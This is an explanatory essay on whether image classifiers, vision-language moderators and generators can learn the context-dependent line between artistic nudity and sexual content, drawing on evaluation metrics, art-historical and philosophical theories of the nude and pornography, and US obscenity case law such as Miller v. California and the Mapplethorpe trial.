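# Can image models learn the context-dependent line between artistic nudity and sexual content?

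## What does the question ask, and which image models does it concern?

Artistic nudity is imagery of the naked body that someone makes or presents as art. Sexual content is imagery that depicts sexual activity or that someone presents to arouse. Many online platforms and makers of image software treat the two differently and leave much of the sorting to machine-learning models. The sorting is hard because the difference lies partly outside the picture, in who made it, where it appears, who it is for and what its purpose is.

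Peter Paul Rubens's painting *The Three Graces* (1630–35) has appeared in several such settings. It hangs in the Prado in Madrid. On the museum's page for the painting, Alejandro Vergara interprets the embracing goddesses as Rubens's thanks "to life and the world" and notes that one of them resembles the painter's second wife. *Breast Mass in a Rubens Painting* (Lazzeri, Lippi and colleagues, 2016), published in a medical journal, includes the left and right Graces in a figure showing Rubens's models with signs of breast disease. *Beyond the Image Frame* describes a medical lesson in which students look for signs of breast cancer in another nude, Raphael's half-naked *La Fornarina*.

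In the summer of 2021, the pornographic video site Pornhub listed *The Three Graces* in "Classic Nudes", a guide to six museums. According to Ocula's *Pornhub Launches Art Guide to Museum Nudes*, the guide combined maps and cheeky audio commentary with six sexually explicit videos inspired by classical paintings. Waite (2021) reported in *Pornhub cuts videos from its erotic art tour amid backlash from museums* that Pornhub had withdrawn the Prado's works by 15 August, after museums complained.

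The words around Rubens's figures changed between these settings, as did the venue, audience and purpose, but the figures stayed the same. A picture's context is everything besides its pixels that bears on its category, including these four things, the author and the period. This panel's context has changed even within museums. Inventories of 1827 and 1834 place it in a *sala reservada*, a closed room for nudes. According to the Clark Art Institute, the Prado kept such a room from 1827 to 1838.

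In *What Is Pornography?* (2001), the philosopher Michael Rea counts something as pornography if one can reasonably believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography, which roughly means attending to it for arousal and caring little about it otherwise. The definition applies to single copies. For example, *Life* magazine printed a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe in 1996, and Rea thinks most people would call the same picture pornographic in *Hustler*. On this account, Pornhub's listing of the Rubens did not turn the panel in Madrid into pornography, but an identical reproduction made for a pornographic site's customers could be pornography.

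### The categories and their overlaps

Nudity means an unclothed body in the picture, for whatever reason, so it covers medical photographs as well as statues. Artistic nudity is one kind of nudity. Whether it can also be sexual is disputed, and some definitions assume an answer. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit of image generators, describes artistic nudity as the body in "a non-sexualized or aesthetic form". That wording is hard to reconcile with erotic art, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art* defines as art that is meant to stimulate its audience sexually and to some extent succeeds. Goya's *Naked Maja* is one of its examples.

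Sexual content and nudity overlap, but either can occur without the other. Nobuyoshi Araki photographed a woman's eye and rotated the picture 90 degrees so that it suggested genitals, although the photograph contains no nudity. An anatomy textbook shows genitals but is not sexual content.

Pornography is the explicit form of sexual content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship* discusses several definitions, and a common one is sexually explicit material designed primarily to arouse. Under this definition, a film that arouses its audience mainly to make a political point is not pornography. Other writers apply the word only to material that is obscene or that harms women. A model trained on labels that follow their definitions would have to learn a moral judgment as well as a description. Philosophers also disagree about whether a work can be both art and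 pornography.

Obscenity is the legal category of sexual material that a state may punish, and it is narrower than pornography. According to Salem Press, pornography that is not obscene may be constitutionally protected in the United States. Courts there consider artistic value when deciding whether material is obscene.

Engineers need measurable substitutes for these categories, and the ones they use vary a great deal. The labelling rules of *GuardPaint* (2026), a safety method for image generators, classify classical artwork with nudity as safe, along with swimwear and medical imagery. Riccio et al. (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, also assume that a classifier should allow artistic nudes, though they grant that grey areas exist. By contrast, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), a study of how to remove concepts from a generator, counts any of nine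 exposed body parts as "nudity", including feet, armpits and the belly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures skin exposure as the area of bare body skin divided by the area of the whole visible person, including clothes, face and hair. A nude Rubens goddess and a nude porn performer in the same pose would score about the same. Measures of exposed skin may suit these studies, but a model can do well on them without having learned anything about art.

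### Three kinds of model

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores an image, usually for nudity or pornography. Early ones used convolutional networks, which build up from small local patterns; newer ones use transformers, as *KidsNanny* (2026) recounts. NudeNet looks for nudity under 18 labels. A classifier from the image company Freepik sorts pictures into four levels, from neutral to high. The detector from LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, returns one number between 0 and 1. Part of the line between safe and unsafe depends on the threshold the user picks. In its tests, *SafeVision* (2025) set the threshold at 0.8 for LAION's detector and 0.5 for NudeNet, whereas *Beyond Text Prompts* used 0.6 for NudeNet.

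LAION's detector works on embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, rather than directly on pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network uses to represent an image or text. Items that are alike in ways that mattered for the training task get similar embeddings, so a simple classifier can often separate one group from another.

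None of these classifiers has an input for the venue or the caption, so each gives the same file the same score whether it came from a museum's website or a pornography site.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so a moderator can give it a policy and a caption along with the picture. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the text and images of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with up to three layers of policy: the definitions of the labels, the reasons behind them and the detailed rules. Some developers train such models further to make dedicated safety filters, such as LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. But a model that accepts text may still not judge an image in context. ShieldGemma 2's developers, quoted in *KidsNanny*, excluded from its scope images that are unsafe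 only because of how the picture and the words embedded in it combine.

An image generator makes a new image from a text prompt. Many generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Commercial services often put separate filters around the generator. This complicates any test, because a user who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the generator was unable to make the image or a filter withheld it. In the audit of generators, for example, a filter flagged two images that Stable Diffusion 3 had already made.

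### Three senses of "learn"

A model might *represent* the distinction between artistic nudity and sexual content, so that the two kinds of image differ systematically in its embeddings. It might *label* given images correctly, or it might *act on* the distinction when someone asks for a new picture. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The usual way to test whether a model represents a distinction is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's embeddings of labelled pictures. If the probe classifies new pictures well, the embeddings contain information that correlates with the labels, but it may not be the intended distinction. If all the artistic examples are oil paintings and all the sexual ones are photographs, the probe may be detecting the medium. A convincing test would match the two groups for medium, pose and amount of bare skin, and would evaluate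 the probe on whole genres excluded from its training.

Researchers can also alter a representation and see how the output changes. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) compares captions that the vision-language model LLaVA wrote with the ordinary CLIP and with a version altered to suppress unsafe content. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA described a woman on a bed as naked and posing for a photo. With the altered version, it mentioned the bed, the pillow and her smile, but not her nakedness. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the ordinary embedding encoded the nudity and that the alteration hid it. They don't show whether the embedding distinguished an artistic nude from a sexual one.

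For labelling, the basic evidence is accuracy on new images, reported separately for artistic nudes and sexual content. This is enough to test the visible part of the distinction. The context-dependent part needs a stricter experiment that keeps the image fixed and changes the caption, venue or policy. The model's answer should change when the correct label changes and stay the same when the new words are irrelevant. Some cases lack the context needed to determine the correct label, and a good model would indicate this or request the missing context.

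Evidence that a generator can act on the distinction between artistic nudity and sexual content has to come from the pictures it makes. When asked for a charcoal figure study, it should draw a naked body without sexualising it, across many wordings, body types and traditions. If its policy bars sexual content, it should also not produce that content when a prompt calls it art.

Even within one system, the ability to label images can differ from the ability to make them. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that both read and make images, using 646 questions that could be answered either in words or with a picture. On world knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 answered 96% correctly in words and 68% in pictures, while the open model OmniGen2 scored 86% and 36%. However, UniWorld-V1 scored about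 93% both ways, and on instruction following some models did better with pictures than with words. Wang and colleagues also taught models new facts through either words or pictures, and often found little effect on answers in the other form. *GIR-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap: models often had the knowledge a picture required but failed to use it when the prompt only implied what to draw. Neither benchmark is about nudity, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results are a reason to check the images a model makes rather than rely on its good answers about an artist such as Rubens.

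### How the experiments keep score

Most labelling experiments report a few standard measures. Suppose a test set contains 100 sexual images and 100 artistic nudes, and a classifier sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Marked unsafe | Marked safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Artistic nudes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Recall is the share of a class that the model assigns to that class. Here it is 90/100 = 0.90 for sexual images and 60/100 = 0.60 for artistic nudes. A false positive is an artistic nude marked as unsafe, and the false positive rate is 40/100 = 0.40. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are sexual: 90/130, or 0.69. The F1 score combines precision and recall for the sexual class, and it is high only if both are:

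F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.78

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The classifier agrees with the correct labels on 150 of the 200 images, or 0.75. A classifier that marked a random 65% of the images unsafe would agree with the labels on half of them, or 0.50. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

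Precision, F1 and kappa also depend on how common each kind of image is. In a museum archive of 1,000 nudes and 10 sexual images, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag 9 of the sexual images and 400 of the nudes. Its precision would drop to about 0.02 and its F1 to about 0.04.

Real moderation data show a similar effect. Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.5 the full Bluesky policy and tested it on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% of which their annotators judged unsafe. Its F1 was 0.92 on those posts but 0.60 on random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe. Recall also fell, from 0.97 to 0.67, so the rarity of unsafe posts does not explain the whole drop. Among the random posts, every post that Bluesky's own system flagged was unsafe, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. All these figures cover threats, self-harm and other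 harms as well as nudity.

Kappa can also measure agreement between people, whose judgements supply the correct labels. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, with a kappa of 0.81. When two authors had to pick the better decision in cases where two models had disagreed, their kappa was 0.27. When people agree that weakly, a model's low score against one person's labels is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the line.

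## How have art historians and philosophers separated the nude from pornography?

The British art historian Kenneth Clark opened *The Nude* (1956) by distinguishing "naked" from "nude". In the passage that The Victorian Web quotes, being naked means lacking clothes and feeling some of the embarrassment that goes with it, while "nude" suggests a "balanced, prosperous, and confident" body, which an artist has re-formed. Clark therefore called the nude a form of art rather than a subject for it. He thought a painter could more or less transcribe a tiger or a snowy landscape, but with the body "we do not wish to imitate; we wish to perfect". In his view, people who complain that a painted neck is too long already have an ideal body in mind.

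Clark thought that European artists had used symmetry, measurement and a "principle of subordination" to turn Venus from an image of physical desire into a celestial one. But in the same book he said that a nude that stirs no erotic feeling at all is bad art. In evidence to Lord Longford's committee on pornography, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said, however, that art belongs to "the realm of contemplation" and loses its true character when it becomes an incentive to action.

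### Two paintings and three accounts of the nude

In Titian's *Venus of Urbino* (1538), a naked woman lies on a couch and looks out at the viewer. Édouard Manet reworked the composition in *Olympia* (1863), replacing the goddess with a Parisian prostitute of his own day. The two women lie in much the same position and show about as much skin, so neither pose nor exposure explains why *Olympia* caused a scandal while Titian's painting became a model of the nude.

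Clark, in *The Nude*, held that the genre needs "an austere tradition of design", and he thought Titian's nudes illustrated this best. Although Titian could have painted any pose he liked, he gave his *Venus of Urbino* almost exactly the pose of Giorgione's Venus, which Titian had finished thirty years earlier, changing only the right arm and the breast. In *Olympia*, Manet kept the design but gave the woman a particular face. According to Art UK's *The naked muse*, Clark thought that so individual a head on a naked body put the whole premise of the nude at risk. Rimanelli, in *The nude stripped bare*, quotes Clark's explanation of the scandal, which was that *Olympia* reminded the men who saw it of the circumstances in which they knew real nakedness. Rimanelli takes these circumstances to be brothels.

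The art historian T. J. Clark later studied what Paris critics wrote about Manet's *Olympia* in 1865. According to extracts on a web page about the painting, only four of sixty critics liked it, and the rest saw the woman in it as "neither a nude, nor a prostitute". Rimanelli notes that the critics also did not mention its debt to Titian, although they had readily named the source of Manet's *Déjeuner sur l'herbe*. This complicates Kenneth Clark's account, because the painting's austere design did not make *Olympia* a nude for viewers who could not or would not connect it with the tradition.

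The critic John Berger, in *Ways of Seeing* (1972), kept the distinction between "naked" and "nude" but reversed the value of the two words. "To be naked is to be oneself", he wrote, whereas a nude is on display to others who do not recognise her for herself. He thought that the main character in most European nudes was a man outside the frame, and that the painter had arranged the woman's body for him. In Bronzino's *Allegory of Time and Love*, Cupid kisses Venus, but she turns her body towards the viewer. Berger thought a mythological title changed little. Peter Lely's *Venus and Cupid*, for example, was a portrait of Charles II's mistress Nell Gwynne, which the king showed to envious guests. Berger also compared the face of a model for a famous Ingres painting with one from a girlie magazine and found the same expression of "calculated charm".

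Berger allowed for perhaps a hundred exceptions among hundreds of thousands of nudes. One is Rubens's portrait of his second wife with a fur slipping from her shoulders. Rubens painted her thighs about nine inches too far to the left to join her hips, so the two halves of her body seem to turn separately. Berger wrote that her soft flesh keeps breaking the conventions of ideal form. Clark treated departures from the ideal as faults, but here they make the picture a painting of a loved woman. In the two test cases, Berger thought that Titian's woman plays the traditional role and that Manet's has begun to question it, "somewhat defiantly".

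Berger relied on gaze, expression and the turn of a body, which are visible but which people interpret differently. The philosopher Roger Scruton looked at the same *Venus of Urbino* and found a person rather than an object on display. He argued that her face, not her sexual organs, draws the attention. Wind, in *Pagan Mysteries of the Renaissance*, conceded that the picture looks like undisguised hedonism. But he identified the garment that the servants have taken from the chest as the mantle of Venus, an attribute of the celestial goddess, which Titian had reduced to comfortable domestic clothing. Viewers who do not know the attribute see only ordinary clothing.

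In *The Female Nude* (1992), Lynda Nead rejected the choice between Clark and Berger. Both men assume that there is first a natural body, which art then perfects or falsifies. Nead argued that people never see a body free of cultural conventions, whether they call it naked or nude. In her account, the purpose of the nude has been to contain the female body. Artists gave it firm outlines and a smooth, closed surface, and critics and institutions used this contained body to mark where art ends and obscenity begins. People use this contrast to police women's bodies as well as pictures, because a body that does not fit the outline is treated as indecent. On this argument, Titian's Venus is the contained body and the outcry of 1865 is an instance of the policing. In T. J. Clark's summary of that outcry, quoted by Rimanelli, the critics saw a "rubber-covered gorilla".

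Nead's argument is better at explaining whom the line serves than at classifying a given picture. But it suggests that the line should move when institutions feel threatened, and the philosopher A. W. Eaton (2018) found something similar in sixteenth-century Italy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eaton argues that the separation of erotic art from pornography began there as a matter of class. On this account, erotic images became unacceptable because printing made them widely available, not because they were unusually lewd. *I modi* fits this explanation. Giulio Romano, a pupil of Raphael, drew couples in sixteen sexual positions, and Marcantonio Raimondi engraved the drawings. Censors suppressed the prints so thoroughly that none of the originals survives.

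### The usual contrasts and their counterexamples

Philosophers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether one work can be both art and pornography. Some writers settle this by definition. George P. Elliott defined pornography as a representation of erotic acts that offends decency "without aesthetic justification". In *Who Says Pornography Can't Be Art?*, the philosopher Hans Maes objects that such a definition assumes the answer it should help people reach. He finds the same fault, though less obvious, in Rea's definition, because it excludes from pornography a picture with enough artistic interest to hold its audience without arousal.

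Maes prefers to say that the maker of pornography intends to arouse an audience by directing its attention to sexually explicit content. On this account, the explicit content must be the means of arousal. A film might contain a tender love scene that is meant to arouse but shows nothing explicit, and an explicit visit to a gynaecologist that arouses nobody. It would have both an arousing aim and explicit content without being pornography.

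A neutral definition makes it possible to test the contrasts that critics usually draw between art and pornography. Maes grants that these contrasts fit typical cases. Rembrandt's *Bathsheba at Her Bath* shows a woman holding King David's summons and sadly foreseeing what will follow. Almost everything critics say about art is true of this painting and false of *Hustler*. But the claim that a strict boundary separates art from pornography is stronger, and a single good counterexample is enough to refute it.

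Clark's contrast between contemplation and arousal is the oldest of these distinctions, since Arthur Schopenhauer had already argued in 1818 that paintings designed to excite lust put an end to contemplation. If Clark's reason is that art must not move people to act, it also excludes the Isenheim Altarpiece and Delacroix's *Liberty Leading the People*. If he objects to sexual arousal in particular, the hard case is shunga, the Japanese woodblock prints of explicit sex that leading artists such as Utamaro and Hokusai designed. Maes (2011) points out in *Art or Porn* that people used them in brothels and private bedrooms. A defender of the contrast has to deny either that Hokusai's prints are art or that their makers meant them to arouse, and both denials are hard to believe.

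Many critics add that art is original and pornography formulaic. Most pornography is formulaic, but so are Westerns and Gothic cathedrals, which can still be art. Kieran (2001), in *Pornographic Art*, compares pornography to religious icons. An icon painter has to depict a holy person in a way that serves devotion, but can choose the saint, the treatment and the amount of detail. Similarly, a pornographer has to be explicit but can choose the angle, light, framing and point of view. Hokusai's print of a fisherwoman with an octopus uses the stock subjects and flat colour of its school, yet Kieran considers it a powerful picture of sexual absorption. Clark can hardly object to formula, since he admired Titian for returning to so few poses.

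Scruton argues that art reveals a person as a subject, while pornography turns people into objects. Kieran answers with Correggio's *Jupiter and Antiope* and Courbet's *Le Sommeil*, whose sleeping naked women offer the viewer little except flesh, though nobody doubts that the paintings are art. He counts Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, which led to an obscenity trial, among the art that shuts out its subjects' point of view. The contrast also fails because some pornography presents people as subjects. Pornographic stories often dwell on what the characters want and feel, because readers find that arousing, and Maes cites feminist pornography such as the Swedish collection *Dirty Diaries*, whose makers put the women's experience at the centre.

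The last proposed distinction is that art has many layers, while pornography has a single purpose. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all pornographic works from France and England between 1500 and 1800 also attacked religious or political authority. In the novel *Thérèse Philosophe* (1748), the sex scenes illustrate a theory that human beings are machines.

### Levinson's argument from attention

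Counterexamples leave open the possibility that the examples are mislabelled, so the more serious attempts to separate art from pornography rest on an argument. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson (2005) reasoned as follows:

1. Erotic art aims centrally at aesthetic experience.
2. Pornography aims centrally at sexual arousal and release.
3. Aesthetic experience involves attention to form, medium and manner.
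4. Arousal of the pornographic kind excludes that attention, since the viewer looks through the picture to the bodies in it.
5. The two responses are therefore incompatible.
6. So nothing can be both erotic art and pornography.

Levinson also offered weaker conclusions, down to the claim that nothing can succeed as both at the same time.

Maes accepts the premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. Levinson's argument also needs the assumption that nobody can coherently aim at two incompatible responses. People often do this by aiming at different moments, different audiences or different parts of a work. In *The Bourne Ultimatum*, Paul Greengrass uses long takes that viewers are not meant to notice on a first viewing, while they follow the action, but can admire on a second. Quentin Tarantino's *Kill Bill* offers fight scenes to teenagers and references to other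 films to film buffs. A pornographic film could also seek different responses on different viewings or from different audiences.

Levinson's weakest conclusion still holds, because it concerns only one viewer's attention at one moment. But curators, judges and moderators have to classify objects, and the same object can be viewed many times.

Kieran had already questioned the claim that arousal excludes attention to form. Rodin drew moving models without taking his eyes off them, which left the drawings full of correction lines and gave the bodies a sense of movement. Many of these drawings are sexually explicit, and Kieran thinks they arouse partly because of how they are drawn. If he is right, paying attention to how Rodin drew will make a viewer more aroused. Levinson distinguishes arousal, the bodily state that precedes sexual release, from stimulation, which consists of sexual thoughts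 and feelings. He thinks stimulation can coexist with attention to form. Maes replies that arousal and stimulation usually occur together. Part of this dispute is about how attention works, and the philosophers rely on examples and introspection rather than experiments.

Egon Schiele's drawings are the hardest case for Levinson. He admits that Schiele made many of them for male patrons who wanted to use them as pornography. He suggests either calling the drawings unusually rewarding pornography or crediting Schiele with an artistic intention as strong as the pornographic one. Maes replies that no art historian will accept that the drawings are not art, and that the second option concedes the combination of aims Levinson set out to rule out. The second objection is stronger, because the first relies on expert opinion, which a determined theorist could reject.

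### Mag Uidhir's argument from purpose

Christy Mag Uidhir (2009) tried to reach the same conclusion without a theory of aesthetic experience. He accepts that art may aim at arousal. His argument relies on manner-specific purposes, which a maker can fulfil only by achieving the result in a particular way.

1. Pornography has the purpose of sexually arousing some audience.
2. That purpose is manner-inspecific: if the audience becomes aroused, the work succeeds, no matter how.
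3. If an artwork has a purpose, that purpose is manner-specific.
4. So if an artwork has the purpose of arousal, that purpose is manner-specific.
5. No purpose can be both manner-specific and manner-inspecific.
6. So nothing that is pornography is art.

The problem is the claim that an artwork's purpose is manner-specific, which Maes reads in two ways. If Mag Uidhir means only the purposes that make something a work of art, the claim is plausible, but the same object may also have a manner-inspecific purpose, so his conclusion does not follow. If he means every purpose an artwork has, the conclusion follows but the claim is false. Benvenuto Cellini's salt cellar for the king of France is meant to hold salt, in whatever manner, so by the same reasoning it could not be art.

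Mag Uidhir defends his view with a test for works that arouse their audience in the way their maker prescribed. Such a work is art if it would have failed by arousing them in some other way, and pornography if it would not. He illustrates this with two ball games. In both, a player wins by throwing the ball through all the hoops, but in only one must she do so in an order she has announced. Getting the announced order right wins either game, and the test is meant to reveal which one she was playing. Maes asks why she could not be playing both. The wrong order would then lose one game and win the other, while the right order would win both with one throw. An artist can likewise want a picture to arouse people and also want it to do so in a way that teaches them something about desire.

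Maes seems to need only the claim that the two arguments show that art and pornography have different standards of success, and that a single work can meet both. It doesn't follow that many works do. Kieran and Maes both concede that most pornography has little artistic merit, but they attribute this to censorship, stigma and cheap production rather than to the nature of pornography.

### Eaton on the objectifying nude

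These debates treat objectification as a mark of pornography from which art needs defending, but Eaton (2012) argues that much of the Western tradition of the female nude also objectifies women. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, a work embodies the "male gaze" if its audience is supposed to see the woman in it primarily as a sex object. On this account, such works encourage viewers to find objectification erotic, and these tastes help to keep women unequal. Eaton makes a similar case against pornography that eroticises inequality, and thinks the prestige of art gives the nude an authority that a pornographic magazine lacks.

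The argument combines an interpretation of pictures with a causal claim about the people who look at them. Berger's examples support the interpretation, but the causal claim needs evidence about viewers, which a close reading of Titian cannot supply. Zoey Lavallee (2016) objects that Eaton generalises from white women, although artists have objectified different kinds of bodies in different ways. A few exceptions, such as Rubens's portrait of his wife, do little to weaken a claim about a whole genre.

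Eaton's argument rules out objectification as a way to tell the nude from pornography, because any test strict enough to classify *Hustler* as pornography on this ground would also classify many works in the Uffizi that way. Eaton does not conclude that objectifying nudes are pornography or that they are not art. Most theories of artistic value allow that a great work can be morally flawed.

### Walton's categories

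Kendall Walton's essay "Categories of Art" (1970) explains how the same visible features can look very different to different viewers, though it is not about nudity. Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*. Each has its own moulded surface, jagged in one and rolling in another. This society would see Picasso's canvas as a flat guernica. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton supposes that it would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless", or perhaps as serene or dull, where we find it violent. We take flatness for granted in a painting and notice the shapes, and they would do the opposite.

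Walton called a feature standard for a category if it helps to place works in that category, as flatness does for paintings. A contra-standard feature tends to disqualify a work, as a solid object glued to a canvas might. Variable features can differ freely within the category. What a work seems to express depends on which of its features the viewer treats as standard, contra-standard or variable. Someone who sees *Olympia* as a nude treats an idealised body as standard and Meurent's particular face as contra-standard, so the face shocks, whereas someone who sees it as a portrait expects a particular face.

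Walton thought a category is more likely to be correct for a work if the work has few contra-standard features in it, if the artist intended people to see the work in it, and if the category was well established in the artist's society. He also favoured categories in which the work comes off better. Maes rejects this last criterion, and for disputed nudes it would favour art, since many pictures come off better as art than as pornography.

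Maes argues that explicitness is contra-standard for erotic art, so critics who see Schiele's drawings only as erotic art keep returning to their explicitness. Explicitness is standard for pornography, so a critic who sees the drawings as pornography can attend to what makes them better than ordinary pornography. Schiele's intentions and the market of the time suggest that pornography is at least one correct category for the drawings.

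Maes does not address the fact that Walton confined his theory to categories whose members people can recognise by looking, such as paintings or works in a Cubist style. "Explicit picture of sex" is such a category, but "picture made to arouse" is not if two pictures can look alike and differ in their makers' aims. So the theory applies to pornography only in so far as pornography has a recognisable look. This limit does not affect Walton's account of correctness, because which category is right for a work depends on history even when the category itself is visible. When Walton later returned to the essay in *Aesthetic Properties*, he still described aesthetic properties as both context-dependent and perceptual.

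For Walton, the relevant history is that of a work's origin, so a pornographic site that lists *The Three Graces* does not change the category in which Rubens made it. Berger thought later uses matter too. He printed a Van Gogh landscape of birds over a cornfield, asked readers to look at it, and told them overleaf that it was the last picture Van Gogh painted before he killed himself. He found it hard to say how the words had changed the image, "but undoubtedly they have". In practice, someone who follows Walton needs to know about Rubens's workshop, while someone who follows Berger or Rea needs to know about the website.

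### Which criteria can one see?

Most of the proposed criteria have a visible part and a part that no picture contains.

| Criterion | What the picture shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal form (Clark) | Proportions, outline, pose | The earlier works behind the pose |
| Display to a spectator (Berger, Eaton) | Gaze, expression, turn of the body | Which of several readings is right |
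| Containment (Nead) | Smooth, closed outlines | Who enforces the boundary, and against whom |
| Explicitness (Maes) | Sexual organs and acts | Usually very little |
| Attention to form (Levinson) | Line, framing, medium | What viewers actually attend to |
| Aim of arousing (Levinson, Mag Uidhir, Maes) | Clues at most | The maker's intention |
| Expected use (Rea) | Clues at most | The audience for that copy |
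| Correct category (Walton) | Standard and contra-standard features | The artist's intention and the categories of the time |
| Availability (Eaton on Italy) | Nothing reliable | Who could get hold of the image |

Explicitness is the easiest of these to see, but it does little by itself to separate art from pornography, since Hokusai and *Hustler* are both explicit. It can also be hidden. In the early twentieth century, when Japanese censors had begun to enforce the laws against shunga, printmakers sold postcards of landscapes with blank space for a message. Buyers who held one up to the light saw a couple having sex.

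## How do courts decide whether a sexual image has artistic value?

A criminal court has to convict or acquit, even when philosophers can't agree on how to classify a drawing. In the United States the charge is obscenity, and for years the Supreme Court could not agree on what the word covered. Starting in 1967, it disposed of 31 cases by simply overturning the conviction whenever at least five justices, each using a separate test, thought the material deserved protection. Justice Potter Stewart gave the shortest test in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), a case about Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*, when he wrote of hard-core pornography, "I know it when I see it." TIME's *Keeping Cincinnati Clean* calls this the most famous definition of pornography, but Stewart was admitting that he might never be able to define it. He then wrote that Malle's film was not hard-core pornography.

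### The three parts of the American test

A majority finally agreed on a definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope. Since that decision, a state may treat a work as obscene only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The average person, judging by current community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
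2. The work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Because a prosecutor has to establish all three, jurors do not weigh art against offence. Serious artistic value protects a work however lewd and offensive it is. The value does have to be serious. Three justices had proposed a test in 1966 that required the prosecution to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", and the majority in 1973 thought this almost impossible to prove. The majority also repeated a remark from an earlier case that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an obscene book. It gave medical textbooks as an example of graphic material with real value.

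Jurors apply the standards of their own community to the first two parts. The U.S. Supreme Court said people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas or New York. It also accepted that two juries might reach different verdicts on the same material. The internet has made it harder to decide which community's standards apply. In 2009 one federal appeals court chose a national standard for online obscenity, and in 2010 another declined to follow it.

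A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court set limits on a jury's freedom in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). A jury in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film that by his account had already played in 29 towns in the state. The justices watched the film and reversed the conviction, noting that the camera stays off the actors' bodies during the sex scenes and never shows their genitals. The film contains some nudity, but nudity alone does not make material obscene. Justice William Rehnquist added that even a unanimous jury could not convict someone for a picture of a woman with a bare midriff.

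Most artistic nudes therefore don't meet the second part of the test, so courts never have to decide whether they have artistic value. The exceptions are nudes that a jury might call a "lewd exhibition of the genitals", which *Miller* lists among the things a state may prohibit. Some of Schiele's drawings could be described that way.

The U.S. Supreme Court clarified whose judgment of artistic value counts in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). The case concerned magazines sold at two adult bookshops in Rockford, and the trial judges had told jurors to consider how ordinary adults in Illinois would view them. The justices held that this was a mistake for the third part of the test, which concerns serious value. Jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, and the answer does not vary with local taste. A work can meet this standard even if only a minority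 of the population sees value in it. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed on this point, took it to mean that a majority may not dictate to art critics or scholars what value they can find in a picture.

Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that jurors would apply the standard in this way. He thought a juror asked to imagine a reasonable person might well assume that the many who see no value in a work are more reasonable than the few who do. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but thought fair decisions about taste were impossible "in the cases that matter", noting that accomplished people had found art in a copy of a soup can.

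The ruling complicates training a model on the American test. A survey of local adults would be reasonable evidence about the first two parts, but it could mislead on the third, because labels that follow the majority of annotators would mark a work as worthless even when a serious minority values it.

### Seven photographs in Cincinnati

The best-known application of the test to pictures is the trial of the Contemporary Arts Center in Cincinnati and its director, Dennis Barrie. In April 1990 the centre opened a retrospective of 175 works by Robert Mapplethorpe. On the opening day, a grand jury brought charges of pandering obscenity over five photographs of gay sadomasochistic subjects, and charges under a separate Ohio law over two portraits of unclothed or partly clothed children. Barrie faced up to a year in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sides Square Off for Mapplethorpe Photo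 Trial* (1990).

Ohio exempted museums from its obscenity law, which could have ended the case, but only if the centre met a statutory definition of a museum that museum professionals did not use. The centre belonged to the American Association of Museums, but in one of two pretrial rulings on context, Judge David Albanese decided that it was an art gallery and not a museum. *Banish Pornography, Mapplethorpe Jury Told* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that he later called it a museum in court by mistake.

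The other ruling was about what "the work as a whole" means for an exhibition. For a novel it means the book, which stops prosecutors from picking out the lewd passages. The defence argued that the whole was the exhibition, which was mostly portraits, flowers and other inoffensive subjects. In *City of Cincinnati v. Contemporary Arts Center*, Albanese held that each photograph was a whole, because a viewer takes in a photograph at a glance and people buy and sell photographs singly. He added that the curator had left the five pictures out of the catalogue and would probably have staged the exhibition without them. He feared that otherwise a gallery could protect any obscene picture by hanging it among enough harmless ones.

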